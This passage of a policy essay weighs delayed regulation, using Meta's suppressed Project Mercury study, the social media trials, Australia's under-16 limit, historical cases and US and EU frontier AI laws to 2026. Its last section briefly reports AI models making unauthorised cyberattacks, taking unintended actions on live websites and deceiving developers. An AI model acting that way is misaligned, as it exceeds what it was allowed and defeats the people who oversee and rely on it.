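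A court filing by school districts suing Meta and its rivals revealed another experiment in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. One employee wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour. According to the school districts, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

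Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. He said Mercury was a pilot for a design meant to remove expectation effects, in which people feel better after quitting because they believe quitting is good for them, and that the pilot had failed to remove those effects. He also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

Participants' expectations can bias the result, as they can in Allcott's experiments, because nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it. Meta should still have published the result with a warning and improved the design. Academics had already published a similar finding about adults in 2020, so Mercury would have added only a little to public knowledge. If the filing is accurate, its suppression matters more as a sign of what companies do with unwelcome results when no one can require them to report.

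### Why outsiders could not run the same tests

A company can hide like counts from a few million randomly chosen users and keep the old design for everyone else. Firms run such tests constantly to find out what increases use. Academics can usually only pay volunteers to quit a platform or use it less. Most public experiments therefore compare using Instagram with using it less or not at all, while many proposed rules concern specific features, such as notifications or endless scrolling.

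Outsiders have also lost access to data. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists track which public posts were spreading. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most journalists cannot. These changes probably harmed research on news and misinformation more than research on mental health, because CrowdTangle never showed what individual teenagers saw or how they felt.

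In December 2021, American senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have required large platforms to give data to approved researchers. It had not passed by the end of 2025. A similar requirement in the mid-2010s could have revealed findings like Béjar's much earlier and let sceptics check them, though companies might have responded by doing less research.

### Europe's right of access

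The European Union's Digital Services Act created such a duty for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Since 2023 these platforms have had to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data, and since 29 October 2025 researchers have also been able to seek non-public data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, security and funding and then orders the platform to provide the data. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to minors. A platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

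The early results mostly concern access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome to obtain. In December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The right to non-public data had existed for only three months when the first American trials began, too short a time to have settled anything about children. Researchers can use that right to obtain the results of tests a company has already run, but not to make the company run new ones.

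### What the courts obtained

American plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 and tried the case in two stages in 2026. In March a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning it had unreasonably interfered with the rights of a whole community.

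The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications "addictive-like". In a 2019 test, teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to people it had classed as groomers. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Meta published regular safety reports, but an expert witness testified that they measured how well the company detected violations, not how often young users encountered harm.

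A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and put warnings on its platforms. The orders apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta planned to appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

The day after the New Mexico jury's decision, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The trial judge upheld the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. Other individual cases produced no verdict. One teenager dropped a lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Meta settled with another during a trial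 in October.

The largest result came from a federal case that state attorneys general filed in 2023. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of trial, Meta settled with 51 states and territories without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of its 2024 revenue.

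No American regulator had obtained anything comparable. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to answer questions about their practices, including their effects on children, and it published a general report almost four years later. The states got changes to Meta's product and an independent auditor who can examine the company's raw data and internal documents.

The public may still learn little from the audits. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. They also note that the settlement does not restrict endless scrolling. Some of the settlement's terms have little evidence behind them. For example, Instagram's own test of hidden likes had found no effect on overall well-being.

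Litigation has another weakness as a source of evidence, because it punishes companies for researching whether their products harm children. The school districts' allegations against Meta's rivals were less detailed than those against Meta, possibly because Meta had done more research and written more of it down.

### How much proof is enough?

Meta's expert witnesses in New Mexico said that scientific studies did not definitively show that social media harms mental health. The judge considered this approach too restrictive and weighed the evidence as a whole, including clinicians' experience and Meta's documents. The judge also accepted an estimate by the health scientist Zachary Ward that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward relied heavily on a 2023 state survey and adjusted for other causes recorded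 in it. His estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as other comparisons between heavy and light users, and seems much less reliable than Meta's own figures on contact between adults and children.

Haidt and Rausch want policymakers to use the standard of a civil trial, which asks whether harm is more likely than not. They argue that children would lose little if social media were wrongly restricted, because they would only have to wait until about 16, while wrongly allowing it could damage millions. This is the comparison of losses in Kaivanto's model, and much depends on whether the loss from restriction is small. Haidt and Rausch themselves cite a survey in which 74 percent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. The New Mexico judge accepted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support they may lack offline.

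Sceptics also doubt the size of the harm. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed ones, and that blaming social media could distract from the real causes of teenage distress. A University of Manchester team followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, the newsletter Haidt founded, accepts that the debate is mainly about whether the effects are large enough to matter.

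The sceptics seem right that social media's average effect on mood is probably small, and that nobody has shown it caused most of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. But an average can hide serious harm to a minority. The dispute also doesn't extend to sexual approaches and extortion, which Haidt and Rausch say no researcher they know of denies. A rule limiting how adults can contact children needed much less proof than a ban on accounts, and the companies had relevant figures by 2019.

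### Australia's age limit

Australia acted before researchers agreed. Since 10 December 2025, it has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. More than 140 experts had opposed the plan in a 2024 open letter, calling it too blunt.

The law made it possible to test whether teenagers benefit when their friends leave social media too. Allcott could pay individuals to leave Facebook, but only a government could try to make a whole generation leave at once. The regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year study with more than 4,000 participants.

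Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that three months after Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect, the share of children with accounts had fallen from 52 to 42 percent. More than eight in ten still used social media, which is possible without an account on some services, such as YouTube. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, while their parents knew less about it. The regulator blamed the companies' weak age checks. It found no significant change in the use of AI chatbots, which some children might have turned to instead.

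A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, and between 15 and 19 percent of adolescents used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16. If use among the younger group would have risen similarly without the law, the law had a somewhat larger effect than the small fall suggests, though the groups are too small to be sure.

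These findings are about compliance and cannot show whether leaving social media improves mental health, because so few children left. The Australian government compared the limit to the minimum drinking age, which many teenagers also break. Britain, France, Spain and others have moved towards similar laws without waiting for the Australian results. If the laws start at different times, researchers could compare countries much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, provided someone collects the same health data before and after.

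### What makes the practice hard to change

Technical lock-in is weak for most features. California's attorney general expects Meta to make the agreed changes within months, and Instagram was able to hide likes years ago. Lock-in is stronger for age checks, because the platforms grew by accepting whatever birth date a user typed. They now have to sort hundreds of millions of existing accounts by age, and the Australian results suggest that they do it badly. The settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish children, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy.

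Users also keep one another on the platforms. Haidt and Rausch describe a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on their campus gave up the apps too, the average student would have paid to join them. Railway gauge persists for much the same reason. Few users were tied to one another in this way when the services were new.

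The companies are in a similar position. An internal Meta presentation from 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent, and time spent brings in advertising revenue. A company that restrains itself may also lose teenagers to its rivals. The settlement reflects this risk. Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block lengthens to nine hours only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta would then also owe another $5 billion.

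Congress could impose the same limits on all the companies but has not. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that minors use. The House never voted on it. Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying that year. Some civil liberties groups also opposed the bill because they feared it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

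Federal judges have blocked several state laws on similar grounds. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports concern that even the terms Meta accepted would not survive constitutional review if a law or court order imposed them. The First Amendment would also have constrained a law passed in 2010, so delay did not create this obstacle.

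## What the historical cases share, and how far they can be trusted

The table lists the answers to the four test questions for each case. Recombinant DNA and Europe's engineered crops began with strict rules instead of a delay, so for those two the second column covers evidence that appeared under the rules.

| Case | Evidence, and who could see it | What became hard to change, and how | Did the evidence alter the rules? | What would probably have happened otherwise |
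|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | Risk experiments; public | Very little | Yes, in steps from 1978 | Faster research, probably no accidents |
| Engineered crops in Europe, from 1990 | Many safety studies; public | The law itself; organic and GM-free sellers relied on it | Slowly and partly, in 2026 | Consumers might still have refused the crops |
| Engineered crops in the US, from 1986 | Food safety studies and resistant weeds; public | Farming that depends on a few herbicides (technical) | Partly in 2020, until a court intervened | Unclear |
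| Stem cell clinics, 2017–21 | Counts of advertisements, scattered injury reports; almost no trials | Public acceptance and state laws (political) | No | Slower growth of an industry already expanding |
| Laboratory-developed tests, 1976–2025 | Isolated failures; no list of tests | Hospitals' dependence on unreviewed tests (technical and legal) | They prompted a rule, which a court struck down | A duty to notify FDA would have produced a list |
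| Swaps, 1989–2010 | Market totals public; positions private | Existing contracts (legal), dealers' influence (political) | Not in 1998; yes after 2008 | Early reporting might have exposed AIG |
| Internet security, from the 1970s | Attacks and faults; mostly public | Email and routing (technical) | Rarely; engineers made most of the repairs | Uncertain; few people had suitable rules ready |
| Section 230, from 1996 | Court cases public; Backpage's files private until a subpoena | Businesses built on unscreened posts (legal and political) | Once, in 2018 | Liability after notice, with more wrongful removals |
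| Online tracking, from 1997 | Privacy notices public; use of data private | Advertising that depends on cookies (technical) | Only for children | More notices, slightly less tracking |
| Social media and children, from 2004 | Mixed studies public; company research private until leaks and lawsuits | Users' ties to one another (technical), lobbying (political) | Through the courts, not Congress | Earlier knowledge of harms such as unwanted contact |

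### Why regulators learned more in some cases

One explanation is that regulators learn when someone has to produce evidence. NIH required data on the weakened bacteria that researchers wanted to use, and FDA learned a lot about laboratory tests from a few months of compulsory submissions in 2020. The stem cell clinics had no such duty and supplied almost nothing. The FTC's privacy surveys fit this explanation worst. No website had to report anything, but the FTC could still collect evidence because anyone can read a privacy notice. A duty to report matters more when the evidence is inside a firm, and even then the regulator has to use its powers. AIG's supervisor could ask about the company's credit default swaps but still did not know how much AIG might owe.

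Another explanation is the speed of the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, recounts that a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. Asbestos takes decades to cause disease, while cholera takes hours, which helped the physician John Snow trace a London outbreak to one water pump within days in 1854. Recombinant DNA fits this explanation worst, because it caused no harm, yet regulators learned more about it than about almost anything else in the table. Sudden harm does not guarantee a response either, since Congress restricted the CFTC weeks after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

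Whether delay produces useful evidence may depend on whether firms gain from having it. Molecular biologists wanted evidence that their bacteria were safe because it would free their own research, whereas a clinic with a product that already sold could only lose from a trial. The banks that lent to Long-Term Capital Management are the clearest counterexample, because they had their own money at stake and still did not find out what the fund owned. Facebook raises a different difficulty, since it profited from studying its users and did so on a huge scale but had no reason to publish unwelcome results.

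The last candidate is reversibility, since people have more reason to collect evidence when it can still change a rule or practice. NIH's guidelines fit this explanation. Europe's crop law fits it worst, because the EU paid for extensive research on engineered organisms even though the law was very hard to relax. Reversibility better explains whether officials act on evidence once they have it, though swaps don't fit neatly even there, because the practice proved easy to change once Congress let the CFTC require clearing.

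We cannot tell from these cases which explanation matters most, because the recombinant DNA case supports three of them at once. NIH demanded data, researchers wanted the answer, and the rules were easy to amend. Without that case, all three explanations would look considerably weaker.

### Why failures dominate the record

Historians are more likely to write about delays that ended badly, which can make delay look riskier than it is. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that governments wait to regulate 100 technologies and 10 turn out to be harmful. If historians write about eight of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones, 80 percent of the histories will describe a failure, although only 10 percent of the delays failed.

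The European Environment Agency's first volume has this problem by design. Its editors chose 14 case studies from well-known hazards, all of them what the agency calls false negatives, where governments treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Many of the authors had taken part in the events. The chapter on the ozone layer, for example, is by Joe Farman, who discovered the hole in it. Participants know the details, but they are unlikely to conclude that their own warnings deserved less attention. Reviewing the volume in *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard agreed that governments should have taken more notice of some warnings but found the picture "a little less clear" for others.

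The editors did look for false positives, cases in which governments acted on a risk that proved not to exist. They invited industry representatives to submit examples and discussed several, but found none suitable. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added a chapter on false positives. Its nine chapters on older health hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and tobacco smoke, again describe false negatives. The agency concludes that, across these cases, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. That may be true of all nine, but it is to be expected when editors choose hazards that governments neglected.

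### How many alarms were false?

In their chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to count the opposite mistake, false positives. They found 88 alleged cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation, and one major source was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

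Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted to reduce a risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones, then on journal articles.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
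| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives differ a good deal. From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin. The sweetener causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism does not operate in people. American regulators held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, for years after the late 1960s. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to make up for expected losses to a crop disease, which then did little damage.

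In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers and one died, the government set out to vaccinate the entire population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations, when evidence linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. This would have preserved the option to act, but other officials thought that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. Of the historical cases, only irradiation closely resembles a premature rule on a new technology.

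Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. Their count undermines the critics' list, since people who wanted to prove over-regulation had presumably chosen their best examples. But it is poor evidence of how often early rules are mistaken. Four false positives in 88 cases is about 5 percent, four in the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false positives is 12.5 percent, and neither figure comes from a representative sample of early rules.

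Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to how an earlier version of the study classified cases. Cox argued that it labelled uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by the main finding.

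The standard for calling an alarm false was also very demanding, because science can seldom prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner left genetically modified organisms among the undecided cases, despite reassuring research that the European Commission had summarised in 2010. Their definition of a false alarm leaves out excessive rules on real risks. They class acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, but that damage does not settle how strictly governments should have controlled it.

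The share of mistaken cases was very different in a review that counted warnings rather than rules. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken. The cases came from an earlier collection, whose compiler had chosen from more than 200 news stories without strict criteria. Valid warnings had more often begun with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than with a government official or campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

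### What a random sample can change

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) examined whether Europe or the United States regulated risks earlier and more strictly. To reduce selection bias, they gathered nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. They then scored how strict each side's rules were for every year from 1970 to 2004.

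The random sample showed no significant difference in caution between Europe and the United States on average over the period, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. The political scientist David Vogel had described a much larger reversal in a book based on prominent cases. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the cases were chosen. Only 5 percent of the random sample showed the reversal Vogel described.

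Hammitt and colleagues' method took about two years. Their lists came mostly from academic research on how people perceive risk, so hazards that nobody had studied could not appear. They also measured how strict the rules were, but not whether the rules were right. A comparable study of regulatory delay would have to randomly sample technologies as of when they were new, then record what regulators did and what happened next. Without such a study, we don't know how often waiting succeeds.

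### Restraint that seems to have worked

Waiting proved right in some of the 11 cases where an alarm led to no regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and several large studies then found no link. But the 11 cases also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, so the absence of regulation does not mean that the alarm was false.

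Regulators chose a middle course between banning nitrites and doing nothing. These preservatives can form cancer-causing compounds, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount, required an ingredient that blocks the compounds from forming, and began testing bacon. Within a year after testing began, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the compounds.

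According to Viscusi (2024), American death rates from accidents at home and at work fell throughout the twentieth century, beginning long before the government created its main safety agencies. The death rate from motor vehicles rose at first as people drove more, but even that peaked in 1937. This is good evidence that safety can improve without a dedicated regulator, but the rates might have fallen faster with one. Employers also faced lawsuits and state compensation laws, and injuries from falls and crashes were easy to see.

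### Steamboats, medicines and the red flag

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, looks to older rules for lessons about a California AI bill. Its most detailed case is American steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that year, but the law let local judges appoint the inspectors and did not define a safe boiler. Congress set detailed standards and licensed pilots and engineers in 1852, 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people. It created a national inspection service in 1871, six years after the *Sultana* exploded with more than 2,400 people aboard.

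The vague first law did not prevent better ones, but it took 33 years and several disasters to get an adequate system. Lack of evidence was only part of the reason for the delay. The government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions in the 1830s, but much of what the institute recommended did not become law until 1852.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 shows the risk of relying on information alone. It punished false labelling, but the Supreme Court held that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. A seller could therefore describe the ingredients accurately and still promise to cure cancer. The law also did not require anyone to test whether a product was safe or effective, so regulators got little of the evidence they needed.

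Britain's locomotive acts are the note's example of harm from an early rule. An act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. Legislators had reason to worry, because steam engines weighing up to 14 tons frightened horses and had already been involved in fatal accidents. Railway and carriage businesses also lobbied for limits on a competitor. But the law also covered the much lighter cars that came later. In 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from the walking escort and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

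The note repeats the common view that the acts cost Britain its early lead in motoring. The acts did make cars almost useless on British roads, but practical petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the acts held them back for about ten years, not thirty. It is hard to know whether Britain would otherwise have led the industry. The acts show how a rule written for one machine can persist after engineers have built a very different one, much as Europe's 2001 crop law came to cover gene editing.

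The note concludes that regulation of new technologies succeeds only when it has technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. The steamboat case is consistent with that, but three sets of laws chosen to illustrate failure cannot establish what regulation needs to succeed.

### How strong an inference the cases allow

One good case is enough to show that something can happen. NIH showed that a regulator can relax strict early rules within a few years, and the history of swaps shows that public evidence of danger can fail to produce a rule. But because these cases were picked by hand, they can't show how often either happens, and adding more hand-picked cases wouldn't change that.

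Comparisons within a case are more reliable than comparisons between cases, because fewer other things differ. FDA's experience before and after it required submissions for Covid-19 tests is better evidence about requirements to give regulators information than any comparison of a case about bacteria with one about banks. The ten cases are also less independent than they look. Most are American, and the US government made its main decisions on swaps, Section 230 and online privacy between 1996 and 2001, when leaders of both parties favoured light regulation of new markets. Similar outcomes in those three cases are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the cases came from different periods or countries.

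There is fairly good evidence that waiting alone does not reveal what firms know. It did not do so for clinics, laboratories, swaps dealers or social media companies, even though they had different technologies and mostly different regulators. The nearest exception is the central database of credit default swaps, which dealers supported after the Federal Reserve had stepped in. The evidence that delay usually leads to lock-in is weaker. Cookies and email became hard to change, but standard swaps and Instagram's like counts did not.

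## Frontier AI since 2023: what waiting has revealed and what has become hard to change

Nobody knows yet how the delay in regulating frontier AI will turn out, so any verdict on it is provisional. This also means the case was not chosen because it went badly, which avoids one bias of the historical record.

Governments relied on promises at first. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release. That year Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held off-the-record meetings with executives and researchers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy a consequential mistake because the public could not see what senators were learning. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government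 their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that no published model was then known to have reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Besides its information duties, the bill contained a substantive rule that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

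Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a threshold based on model size could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. But he agreed with the bill's author that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts for help. This delay was better organised than most of the historical ones because Newsom commissioned a study, whereas the FDA gave stem cell clinics three years and hoped they would volunteer evidence.

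That study became the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which took one of its warnings from the early internet. The report reviewed existing research and past cases and included no new tests. The June 2025 version noted that the evidence of risk from weapons and from loss of control had grown since the March draft. It recommended more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment.

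The first three recommendations became law quickly. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after the veto (Governor Newsom's office, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Akin Gump, *Executive Order N-5-26*). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unlike the FTC with websites, California can therefore require companies to make promises as well as enforce them, though each company still decides how much to promise.

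Third-party assessment took longer. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026. According to Senator McNerney's office, SB 813 carries out one of the panel's main recommendations by setting up independent organisations to assess AI systems, though using them is voluntary.

The veto's objection to size thresholds had little effect on these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, shows that SB 53 and later laws elsewhere kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California officials must recommend updates to the definitions, which partly meets Newsom's concern. The larger change from the vetoed bill was to developers' duties, because SB 53 dropped the outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky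 models. Opposition to those requirements probably mattered at least as much as any lack of evidence.

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act closer to California's. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the states' most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such laws make it harder for a company to abandon good practice, but they produce little information beyond what careful companies already published.

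### Europe kept its frontier rules and postponed others

The European Union legislated earlier. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. All providers must document their models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risks, and its provider must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

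The EU postponed a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The postponement shows that a legislature can delay its own rules after passing them, but it is not a European retreat on frontier AI, which other rules in the act cover.

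### The federal drafts and the position in December 2026

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts that sweeping proposal with the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. In exchange, the draft proposed federal disclosure rules and regular audits by licensed organisations.

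Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains its terms. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need outside assessors to check continuously whether they were managing catastrophic risk adequately. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90, but renewal would require a new finding.

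The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill's summary gives no expiry date for this preemption, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. The derivatives law of 2000 also overrode state law, but it left the federal regulator unable to write its own rules. The FRONTIER Act would give a new federal official that power, so preemption would carry less risk of leaving no one able to write rules, though the country would still depend on that one official.

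A third proposal, a draft by Senate negotiators, emerged in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Trahan had released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, effective in January. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration, which had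 set up a voluntary testing scheme in June.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force, with a transition for older models | Documentation, risk evaluation, incident reports |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Conditions on uses such as hiring and credit |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
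| California SB 813 | Starts in January 2027 | Voluntary independent assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Similar duties and independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Audits, emergency orders, preemption |

### Evidence since the veto and where it came from

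Developers' own tests supplied some of the early evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies published their reasoning before any law required it. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their risk assessments.

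The UK government's AI Security Institute has produced the clearest measurements of dangerous ability by testing whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small test network. That network was weakly defended, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

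Waiting contributed to this finding only in that the model had to exist before anyone could test it. The British government paid for the testing and built up the staff to do it. NIH similarly funded experiments on recombinant DNA, but it could also make grants conditional on data.

Of all the evidence, incidents depend most on actual use. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) describes frontier models that have "gone rogue" with unauthorised cyberattacks. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites.

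These cases are useful evidence because they happened outside a simulation and nobody designed them to provoke bad behaviour. They also show the limits of current reporting duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though the definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company may therefore have no duty to report an unintended action that causes no such harm.

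### What outside reviewers saw that the public did not

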